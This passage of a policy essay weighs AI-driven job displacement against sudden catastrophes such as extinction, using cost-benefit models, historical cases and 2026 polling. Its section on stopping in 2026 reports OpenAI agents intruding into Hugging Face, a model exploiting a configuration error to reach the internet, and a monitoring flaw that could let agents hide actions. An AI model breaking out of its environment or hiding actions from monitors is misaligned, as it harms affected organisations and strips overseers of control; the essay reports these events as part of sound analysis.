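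This doesn't refute the basic argument. The first dollar would be worthwhile if the risk were 2.5 percent instead of 1 percent, or if spending were two and a half times as effective. Counting deaths in other countries would also strengthen the case for spending. But the claim that a country should spend at least 1 percent of its output for purely selfish reasons requires a higher risk or more effective spending than Jones's main case assumes.

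Jones's assumptions also provide a check on Programme B. If spending a year of American output, about $29 trillion, would remove half of the removable risk, the first $1 billion would lower the risk of extinction by about 0.12 in a million. That is a fifth of what Programme B needs to match Programme A. His figure is a guess as well, and the first few safety measures may be much cheaper than his smooth curve implies. Still, someone who wants to put extinction first has to explain why a particular $1 billion would reduce the risk at least five times as much.

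### Very large losses and very small chances

Expected value calculations can fail when the possible losses have no limit. The economist Martin Weitzman showed this for climate change in 2009 with his "dismal theorem". Suppose a dollar becomes four times as valuable each time people's consumption halves. If each further halving is a fifth as likely as the one before, its contribution to the expected value of a future dollar is four-fifths as large, and the contributions add up to a finite total. If each further halving is a third as likely, the contributions keep growing and the total is infinite. Society should then apparently give up almost everything today to guarantee one more dollar in the future.

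Weitzman thought the second case was realistic because nobody has enough data to rule out extreme outcomes. When the spread of possible temperatures is unknown, their distribution has a fatter tail than when it is known, meaning that probability falls more slowly as outcomes get worse. His critics replied that no loss is infinite, and Programme B's calculation accordingly caps the loss at 8 billion deaths. A cap makes the total finite, but the answer then depends heavily on where someone sets it, as the difference between 8 billion people and 808 billion shows.

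Infinite gains cause the same problem as infinite losses. If wellbeing rises without limit as people get richer, then in Jones's model it is optimal to accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. He finds this unappealing, and it is a good reason to distrust unlimited values on either side of the comparison.

In a thought experiment called *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring back a fortune tomorrow. You think there is one chance in a trillion that he is telling the truth, so he offers a larger fortune. He can raise the offer faster than you can reasonably lower your estimate of the chance that he will pay, and eventually handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it.

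One proposed remedy is to ignore very small probabilities. In the 18th century, the naturalist Buffon suggested treating anything less likely than about one in 10,000 as impossible, since that was roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within the next day, and such a man doesn't worry about it. By this rule, a government might ignore Programme B. But the rule can apply either to the probability of the disaster or to the amount by which the programme reduces that probability. A 1 percent chance of extinction this century wouldn't be tiny, even if one programme reduced it by only a tiny amount.

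Applying the rule to each programme's effect separately would be a mistake. Ten thousand programmes that each cut the risk by one in a million would together cut it by one percentage point, but a government that ignored each of them would fund none. Similarly, a seat belt is extremely unlikely to save a life on any one short journey, but someone who never wore one for that reason would run a serious risk over a lifetime.

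Programme B also differs from the mugger's offer because its odds don't depend on what it promises. Someone who doubts the one-in-a-million estimate can examine what the programme would do, which step towards disaster it would block, and how often similar efforts have worked. If its supporters can answer only by pointing to more future people, they are doing the same thing as the mugger, who promises more when someone doubts his odds.

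### Several catastrophes at once

Even with sound estimates for every danger, a government can't always decide about each one separately. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, illustrate this with two disasters that are certain to happen, each of which would halve consumption. Preventing one is worth giving up 40 percent of present and future consumption. Preventing both is worth 60 percent rather than 80, because people who have already given up a lot find each further sacrifice more painful.

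Suppose that preventing either disaster costs 35 percent of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, because its benefit of 40 percent exceeds its cost, but society should pay for only one. In Martin and Pindyck's measure of welfare, where a number closer to zero is better, preventing neither disaster scores −5, preventing both scores −4.73, and preventing one scores −4.62. When the projects are large, the best choice may not include the project that looks best alone. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three disasters in which society should pay for the two projects that look less attractive alone and accept the third disaster.

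Many small projects can together create the same problem. If preventing each of many disasters is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent, society should prevent only 17 of them, or only 6 if people are more averse to losing consumption.

At $1 billion each, Programmes A and B are much too small to noticeably affect workers' incomes, so a government can compare them directly. If governments followed Jones and spent 8 or 16 percent of output on AI safety, the taxes would leave workers with less to live on. A further loss of income from displacement would then hurt them more, but so would the additional taxes needed to prevent it.

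The disasters in this model destroy wealth without killing anyone, a limitation that Pindyck and Martin (2017) set out to remove in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*. Risks of extinction can affect one another in the opposite way, with progress against one making work on another more valuable, because the people that work saves are less likely to die anyway. If an engineered plague and an AI takeover each had an independent 50 percent chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving both would be 25 percent. Removing one danger would raise that chance to 50 percent, and then removing the other would raise it to 100 percent. A lower risk of extinction also makes it more valuable to prevent displacement decades from now, because more of the workers it would harm can expect to be alive.

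## Whether society can correct its course in time

Many people think that society can adapt to slow dangers as they develop but has to prepare for sudden ones in advance. This is a sensible default, but it assumes that people use the time a slow danger gives them, and they often don't. A government that followed this rule would spend on plague defences now and put off most help for displaced workers until it knew who they were.

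### What a correction requires

People can correct a harmful course only if they see a signal that something is wrong and agree on the cause. Someone must then be able and willing to act before lock-in, the point after which reversing the course is no longer practical. The delays at each step add up. If a harm takes 10 years to become visible, experts argue about its cause for another 8, and a legislature needs 7 to pass a law and put it into effect, the correction takes 25 years and comes in time only if lock-in takes longer than that.

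Seven years may be too long for AI in any case. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. In four years, he writes, AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Slow harms are often hard to detect. Four years after ChatGPT's release, economists still disagree about how much AI has contributed to the fall in hiring of young Americans in exposed jobs. People also get used to gradual losses. In 1995, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly used the term "shifting baseline" to describe how each generation of his colleagues took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, and so measured the decline from an already low level. A manager who has only worked in offices without trainees may likewise not notice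 their absence.

People who profit from a slow harm have reason to resist correcting it, even when the evidence is clear. In Wired's *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003), an interviewer told Joy that markets were still pouring money into the fields that worried him. "Because they don't have to pay the bill," he answered. Leaded petrol shows how long such resistance can last. American workers died making the lead additive in 1924, and doctors warned the following year that exhaust fumes would poison the public. The manufacturers defended the product and paid for much of the research on its safety, and the United States did not completely ban it for road vehicles until 1996.

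Few disasters come without any warning, though the first unmistakable signal of a sudden harm may be the disaster itself. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2020), by the political scientists Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard, describes *creeping crises*, threats that build up over time and across borders, with smaller events along the way. Public attention to them comes and goes, and the authorities never do enough. Two dangerous coronaviruses spread from animals to people, in 2002 and 2012, before the one that caused COVID-19. Governments largely failed to use those warnings to prepare their hospitals, but scientists responded by studying coronaviruses, and their research helped companies produce vaccines within a year. A plague can spread in weeks, but the conditions for it, such as cheaper tools for making pathogens, take years to develop, and people can watch them change.

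### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why people so often act too late. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Early in the 20th century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. People later learned about exhaust fumes and traffic deaths, but by then they had built cities around the car.

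The dilemma applies to slow dangers at least as much as to sudden ones. Displacement is easiest to correct while firms still employ people who know the work and can train others. That is also when the evidence of harm is weakest, so a politician who proposed to protect entry-level jobs today would have trouble justifying the expense.

Collingridge expected forecasts to keep failing, so he advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo. An employer could follow this advice by automating one department at a time and continuing to train beginners in the others. The advice is much less useful against an engineered plague, because nobody can release a pathogen on a small scale and then take it back.

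### Acting now or later

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019), Hanson argued that it was probably too early to put much effort into the risks of advanced AI, because people would later know more and have more resources. He compared such work to asking people in the year 1000 to solve nuclear war or social media addiction. They wouldn't have known what a reactor or a computer was, and anything they set up would have been useless by the time anyone needed it.

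Hanson accepted one exception. If powerful AI appeared all at once in a single place and nobody could influence it afterwards, people could only act beforehand. Even if the average wait were two centuries, the chance of it appearing would be about 1 in 200 each year, which he agreed was high enough to justify starting. But he considered this scenario unlikely because most innovation consists of many small improvements. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives, for example, rose fairly smoothly from the early 19th century. If AI progressed the same way, people would see concrete problems before it was too late to fix them.

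Hanson's advice depended on his belief that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. That now looks much too long. The concrete examples he was waiting for also exist, since companies sell capable AI systems and researchers can study how they fail. His 2019 reasoning therefore supports doing a good deal of work in 2026. He also wanted someone to track the automation of American jobs as a possible measure of progress in AI. This would take few resources and give an earlier signal of displacement, which makes it useful even to someone who would otherwise wait.

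The main reply to Hanson is that some options disappear before the evidence arrives. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a danger is real, and that it will do $1 trillion of damage if it is. A $40 billion measure would prevent all of the damage, and in ten years everyone will know whether the danger is real. Waiting until then would save the $40 billion if the danger is not real, but by then the measure may no longer work.

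| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act now | $40 billion |
| Wait, if the measure will certainly still work | $8 billion |
| Wait, with a 10% chance that it will no longer work | $27.2 billion |
| Wait, with a 30% chance that it will no longer work | $65.6 billion |
| Spend $5 billion now to cut that chance from 30% to 10%, then wait | $32.2 billion |

Waiting is better as long as the chance of losing the option is below one in six. If the damage were only $200 billion, waiting would never be worse than acting now. In the last row, a modest payment to keep the option open is better than either acting fully or doing nothing. Such a payment could fund training for a few more people than a firm currently needs, in the case of displacement, or keep a vaccine factory on standby, in the case of a plague.

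If the proof is certain to come too late for the measure to work, as it might be with an engineered plague, waiting costs $200 billion on average. Whether to wait depends on how likely the measure is to stop working before the proof arrives, and a danger's speed is only a rough guide to that. A slow danger can have an early deadline, such as the year when the last people who could run a system without machines retire. The example leaves out harm done during the ten years, which would favour acting sooner, and the return on money invested in the meantime, which would favour waiting.

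### What the year-2000 bug shows

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits and could therefore mistake 2000 for 1900. Little went wrong when the date arrived. Finney took this as a sign that the risk had been low, while Brown and Duguid credited successful prevention. Either explanation would account for the lack of trouble, so to tell them apart, one would have to know what happened where people made few repairs.

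Italy and Russia started late on the Y2K bug and spent relatively little, but they had no more serious trouble than the United States, where repairs cost roughly $100 billion. This suggests that much of the later spending achieved little. It doesn't show that the bug was harmless, because countries that did less to prepare often relied less on computers and could get corrected software from the same international suppliers. Some missed errors did harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

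The alarm was also hard to judge beforehand. In a 1998 post, *Re: Year 2k*, Finney warned that many of the people raising it were selling repair services or books, and that others were survivalists who had been predicting disaster for years. In September 1999, the Los Angeles Times' *'Y2K or Not Y2K': That Is the Question* described a tester who had moved the clocks forward on hundreds of business and government computers without a single failure. The test was sensible, but repairs were well advanced by then, and a computer can pass midnight without trouble and still run a payroll program that gets the dates wrong.

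Finney was probably right that a general collapse was never likely. But programmers found and repaired real faults in the systems of banks, telephone companies and government offices, so he had no good reason to think the danger would have been negligible without their work. Brown and Duguid were closer to the truth about those systems, though they offered no evidence of how bad the failures would have been.

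The bug was unusually easy to deal with. Everyone knew the deadline and the cause, and most organisations could repair their own software and would suffer if they didn't. Neither displacement nor an engineered plague has all these advantages. Fixing the bug also made later warnings less believable, and by March 2000 Finney was citing it against Joy. Hanson told AI Impacts he similarly feared that if people worried publicly about AI too early, others would have learned to ignore them by the time the problem became acute.

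### Nuclear power and modified crops

Brown and Duguid's best examples of society restraining technology are nuclear power and genetically modified crops. *Don't Count Society Out* reports that as late as 1974, experts predicted the United States would have some 4,000 nuclear plants running by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Brown and Duguid give much of the credit to protesters, regulators and worried neighbours, but economics also played a large part. American utilities were cancelling reactor orders before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and construction costs were rising.

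The turn away from nuclear power was also probably a correction in the wrong direction. Utilities burned coal instead, and coal smoke has killed far more people than reactor accidents have. Accidents make the news, but deaths from smoke are hard to distinguish from other deaths from heart and lung disease. Society had institutions that could act, and people used them against the more visible danger.

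Modified crops met resistance faster. In 2000, activists found taco shells containing traces of StarLink, a maize that American regulators had approved only as animal feed. According to Brown and Duguid, its maker had earned less than $1 million from licensing it and now faced costs in the hundreds of millions. When the company responsible has to pay the bill that Joy mentioned, it has a strong reason to act quickly. As with nuclear power, though, the strength of the reaction is a poor measure of the harm. American health officials tested people who thought StarLink had made them ill and found no evidence that they were allergic to it.

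Brown and Duguid also quoted a supporter of food biotechnology who had pronounced it dead. Since then, farmers have more than quadrupled the area they plant with genetically modified crops, mostly in the Americas, while Europe still grows very little. Public opposition can therefore keep a technology out of one region for decades without stopping it worldwide. Europeans gave up little by refusing a cheaper way to grow maize. A region would find it harder to keep refusing machines that could do most human work, because it would be giving up much more.

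### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that Joy took as his model, shows that governments can act against a sudden danger before a disaster forces them to. Most seem to have complied. But the treaty did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth within a year, but outside experts disagreed, and Meselson, the biologist who had helped end the American programme, found the meat explanation plausible. Under the treaty, a country with a complaint could take it to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Boris Yeltsin admitted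 the military's responsibility in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Meselson then led a team that showed the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

The signal in this case was visible, but establishing the cause took 13 years, and nobody outside the Soviet Union had the power to act in the meantime. A small group with a few rooms of equipment would be far easier to hide than the Soviet programme. If such groups are the main danger, a ban that relies on suspicion and diplomatic complaints will rarely catch one in time. Governments would need other precautions that work before anyone suspects a crime, such as screening orders for synthetic genes.

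### Regions that did not adapt

American trade with China is the best-documented test of whether workers adapt to a large but gradual economic change. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (not the Robin Hanson who argued for waiting) compared American regions by how much their industries competed with Chinese imports. The more exposed regions lost more manufacturing jobs and had lower wages and higher unemployment. In later work with colleagues, they estimated that this competition eliminated 2 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011.

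Economists had expected workers to move to other industries or places, but few did. Import competition stopped growing around 2010, but in 2019 the share of people with jobs was still lower in the regions it had hit. In *Places versus People* (2025), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two colleagues found that the number of jobs in those regions had more than recovered after 2010. But the new jobs, in fields such as health care, education, retail and restaurants, went mainly to young adults and immigrants entering the workforce. Most of the former factory workers stayed where they were and never fully made up their lost earnings.

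By the time Autor and his colleagues published strong evidence that imports were causing job losses, most of the damage was done. The United States had a programme for workers who lost their jobs to trade, but applicants had to show that imports had contributed to the loss. The programme paid out very little, and exposed regions received far more in disability, retirement and medical benefits. Shoppers nationwide enjoyed lower prices, so far more people gained than lost, and those who gained had little reason to demand a change.

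A region can therefore recover, as a government that relies on adaptation expects, without the people who already lived there recovering. The regions recovered by employing a new generation in services. Displacement by AI could be harder to recover from if it prevented young people from getting those jobs, since its clearest effects so far are on beginners. But those effects are concentrated in office work, and language models can't yet do most of the jobs that revived the old factory towns.

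### Stopping in 2026

AI developers had several chances in 2026 to show whether they could stop quickly. OpenAI first paused some of its research after the intrusion at Hugging Face. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* notes that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion a week before OpenAI announced that its own system was responsible. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then immediately paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later stopped reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20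 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

One of the stops didn't depend on an accident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, requires safeguards during development as well as before release for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability. On 7 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the company could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached that level in hacking. OpenAI paused internal work that fell short of its stricter security requirements. Because the rule had been written 16 months earlier, the company didn't have to debate what should count as a warning while under pressure to finish the model. The rule also took effect without proof that Astra had reached the critical level.

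Pausing training did not by itself fix the problem. In September, another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year and found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers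 raised safety concerns, according to KTVU.

Anthropic slowed down without an incident of its own to prompt it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on what developers and governments do, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei did back his view with a costly decision to put off pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building Anthropic's next model, from November until at least January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others were following. Smaller-scale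 research continued and would make up for part of the delay.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when pretraining starts, and that the company released new versions of two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. It concedes that the delay was probably real, because Anthropic had already disclosed it to investors in October and a false statement to them would have carried legal risk. Anthropic's shares still rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

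Six weeks is also a short delay given how fast the work is moving. WPXI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that lost six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as in 92 weeks at the old pace. But competition makes a much longer delay difficult. Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of that length over China. He considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, longer than any American lead, and therefore wants an immediate pause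 and negotiations with China.

The pauses show that a developer can stop particular work within days or weeks when it controls the work and accepts the reason, but not that an industry could stop for years or that a company would stop if its investors objected. Amodei wants to make parts of the slowdown compulsory. Anthropic has begun waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help develop more capable ones. According to Tech Trenches, he wants the law to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days.

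None of these pauses was a response to lost jobs. A model that arrives two months late also starts replacing workers two months later, but only as a side effect. Governments could still borrow the idea of a trigger set in advance. They might decide now that support for trainees will increase automatically if hiring of beginners falls below a certain level, whatever the cause. Unemployment insurance already works roughly like this, because workers don't have to prove whether they lost their jobs to a machine or a foreign competitor. But it usually requires a record of previous work, so it does little for graduates who never got a first job.

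## Whether concern for one danger crowds out the other

A government can prepare for displacement and catastrophe in the same year, but many people who work on AI fear that concern about one takes attention and money away from the other. Whether they are right depends on which of these is scarce. People can worry about both dangers at once, but money spent on a vaccine factory can't also be spent on retraining.

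### The charge of distraction

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) describes the hostile reaction. Ryan Calo, a law professor, said that if AI threatened humanity, it did so by worsening inequality, misinformation and the exploitation of natural resources. The computer scientist Mark Riedl pointed out that research money and attention are limited. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, called extinction a "fantasy" that distracted from real issues, and suspected the signatories of trying to weaken the European Union's coming AI Act.

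The editors of the journal Nature soon joined the criticism, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. A House of Lords committee also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks. It did not rule out a catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch makes a milder complaint in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence receives while existing models already need regulation.

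Riedl's complaint is about scarcity, and budgets or surveys could help to test it. Bryson's complaint is about motives, but even if companies did warn of extinction to escape regulation, the warning could be true, and governments could respond by regulating them anyway.

The charge also depends on a chain of causes, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each link. In one version, talk of extinction makes AI seem powerful, which attracts investment and draws attention away from the harm AI already does. But ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the talk of extinction. In another version, talk of extinction makes technology executives prominent, and they draw attention away from present harms. The paper grants that executives who push for self-regulation could have this effect, but questions whether talk of extinction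 made them prominent.

### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less worried about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

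Hoes and Gilardi assigned one group of participants to read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Across the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

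The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms, though the evidence for this was weaker in the third. Participants in the third experiment also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

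One result did suggest that the headlines distracted people from present harms. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the many outcomes they had tested. The third experiment, which had more participants and asked each of them about every kind of outcome, found a rise of 0.11 points, well within the range of chance. A rough calculation from its published figures rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points with 95 percent confidence. Any immediate distracting effect was probably small.

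These ratings came from people who had read a handful of headlines rather than heard about extinction for years. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a legislator with one free slot in a committee's schedule or a foundation with one grant left has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as an answer about funding, expertise or what regulators work on. Hoes is similarly careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

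Even where time is limited, talk of extinction could increase the attention paid to displacement. Suppose a legislature holds 10 hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. After a public alarm about extinction, it holds 30, of which 18 are about extinction. Present harms now get only 40 percent of the hearings, but the number about them has risen from 10 to 12. A critic who looked only at the share would wrongly conclude that extinction had drawn attention away from present harms. The extra 20 hearings did take time from some other subject, though, and displaced workers would lose if that subject was unemployment insurance.

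### What people fear most

The Zurich experiments took place two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and people have heard much more about extinction since then. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos. About 65 percent of Americans saw a "high risk" that AI would eliminate many jobs, 62 percent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, 54 percent saw a high risk of greater economic inequality, and 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. The fear of losing the ability to make decisions, which is close to a fear of gradual disempowerment, is therefore nearly as common as the fear of job losses.

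These figures rank the dangers by how likely people think they are, not by how much people want done about them. Someone who sees a high risk of job losses and a moderate risk of extinction might still want the government to deal with extinction first, because it would be so much worse.

The wording of a question also changes how worried people appear:

- Pollsters for Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In September, 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned.
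- A Politico poll the same month offered levels of risk that AI would destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought it almost certain, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one.
- In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that May and June, 27 percent said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, as Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports.

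Pew Research Center's (2026) question on jobs is easier to interpret because Pew has asked it twice. Pew asked whether AI will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. In June 2026, 71 percent expected fewer jobs, up from 64 percent in August 2024. Concern about extinction also grew, at least among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. The two worries have therefore grown together, but better AI would increase both, so the trend could hide a small amount of crowding out.

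People who worry about one danger from AI also tend to worry about others. In a September 2026 survey for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), those who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about other aspects of AI. A forum post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, argues that this is the normal pattern, citing Hoes and Gilardi. But a general dislike of AI could produce the same correlation even if neither worry strengthened the other.

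In the largest of these surveys, commissioned by Anthropic, YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans in late 2025 about 20 possible harms (Anthropic 2026). Job loss was the most common worry, at 64 percent, and ranked first among both Democrats and Republicans. People mentioned criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". Anthropic has an interest in how the public sees its products, but its job-loss figure closely matches the one in the ABC poll.

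Respondents could flag as many of the 20 harms as they liked. Jain's poll limited voters to their two most important issues, and only 6 percent named AI. A quarter of voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not name AI. That leaves about 2 percent who thought extinction likely and named AI, or roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a leading issue. At least among voters, fear of extinction has not drawn much political attention away from displacement.

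Some campaigners think that people who fear a catastrophe should talk more about everyday harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They report that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for campaigning organisations, and people who express concern in a message test may not act on it politically. If they are right, worry about displacement could help build support for regulating AI in general. But people who join a campaign to save their jobs may lose interest once a law protects those jobs, even if the law does nothing to prevent a plague.

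### Splitting a budget

Money spent on one danger can't be spent on the other, but the more important danger should not necessarily get all of it, because each additional million usually achieves less than the one before.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *x* be the money spent on displacement and *y* the money spent on catastrophe, and suppose that the total benefit is:

*a* × ln *x* + *b* × ln *y*

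Because of the logarithms, each doubling of spending on a danger adds the same benefit. The numbers *a* and *b* reflect how much a doubling is worth, which depends on how bad the danger is and how much money can do about it. One more dollar adds *a*/*x* if spent on displacement and *b*/*y* if spent on catastrophe. If one of these is larger, moving a dollar to that danger increases the total benefit, so the best split makes them equal. Displacement then gets *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the money, and catastrophe gets the rest.

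If *b* is four times *a*, the best split is 20 to 80. When $100 million is split this way, the next dollar adds the same amount on either side, because *a*/20 million equals 4*a*/80 million. The table shows how much of the $100 million each split wastes, which is the amount a funder could lose and still do as much good by dividing the rest in the best proportions.

| To displacement | To catastrophe | Equivalent waste |
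|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $99 million | $35 million |
| $20 million | $80 million | None |
| $33 million | $67 million | $4 million |
| $50 million | $50 million | $18 million |
| $80 million | $20 million | $56 million |

A moderate mistake in dividing the budget costs little. If doubling spending on catastrophe is worth only twice as much as doubling spending on displacement, the best split is 33 percent for displacement and 67 percent for catastrophe, and a funder who chose 20 and 80 percent would waste about $5 million. People who disagree by a factor of two about the weights therefore have less reason to fight over the budget than they may think. Neglecting one danger almost completely is much more wasteful.

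But displacement doesn't necessarily get a substantial share under this model. Someone who counts the 800 billion future people of the earlier example might make *b* a thousand times *a*, and displacement would get about $100,000 of the $100 million. A logarithm also exaggerates the value of the first dollars. On a more realistic curve, the best amount to spend on the less important danger can be zero.

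The shares also apply to everyone's combined spending, of which a single donor controls only a small part. Suppose others already spend $5 million on displacement and $95 million on catastrophe, and a donor has $10 million to add. The best split of the $110 million would give displacement $22 million, so all of the donor's money should go there, even though doubling spending on catastrophe is worth four times as much as doubling spending on displacement. If others had neglected catastrophe instead, all of the $10 million should go there. So the best split for society can require individual donors to fund only one of the two.

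Diminishing returns don't apply when a project needs a minimum amount of money to be useful. Suppose a vaccine factory and a national training scheme each cost $60 million and are useless unless fully funded. A funder who divides $100 million equally between them gets neither. The funder should pay for the better one in full and spend the remaining $40 million on work that is useful at a smaller scale.

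They can also fail when the scarce resource is people. Suppose only 100 engineers can test what advanced AI models can do, and they are needed both to find out whether a model could help build a weapon and to find out how much office work it could take over. If a funder worried about catastrophe offers higher salaries, some engineers will switch to that work, leaving fewer to study displacement. Doubling both budgets would mostly double the engineers' pay until universities trained more of them. This is the strongest version of Riedl's complaint, but it applies only to people who could do either job, so virologists and labour economists, for example, hardly compete.

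The model also assumes that money spent on one danger does nothing about the other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues, much as Kasirzadeh does, that harms from existing AI systems can make other existential risks worse. If mass unemployment weakened the governments that have to stop a plague, then helping displaced workers would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and displacement should get more money than the formula gives it. The paper suggests ways this might happen but doesn't estimate the size of the effect, so the right increase is still unknown.

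### Laws for one danger or both

A badly chosen law could reduce one danger while making the other more likely. Budget decisions don't have this effect, since money spent on retraining leaves less for vaccines but doesn't make a plague more likely.

| Measure | Effect on gradual displacement | Effect on sudden catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Slower development of the most capable AI | Delays new systems, but employers can keep adopting existing ones | Gives safety work more time, unless less careful rivals catch up |
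| Income support | Replaces some lost wages, but makes people depend on the government | Almost none directly |
| Wider ownership of capital | Gives people an income that doesn't depend on work | None directly, but owners may resist a costly pause |
| Audits of AI developers | Little, unless auditors also study how customers replace workers | Can find dangerous abilities and weak security before they do harm |
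| Limits on dangerous biology | None | Make an engineered plague harder to produce |
| Ban on firing decisions by AI alone | Protects some employees from careless dismissal, but doesn't make firms hire | None |

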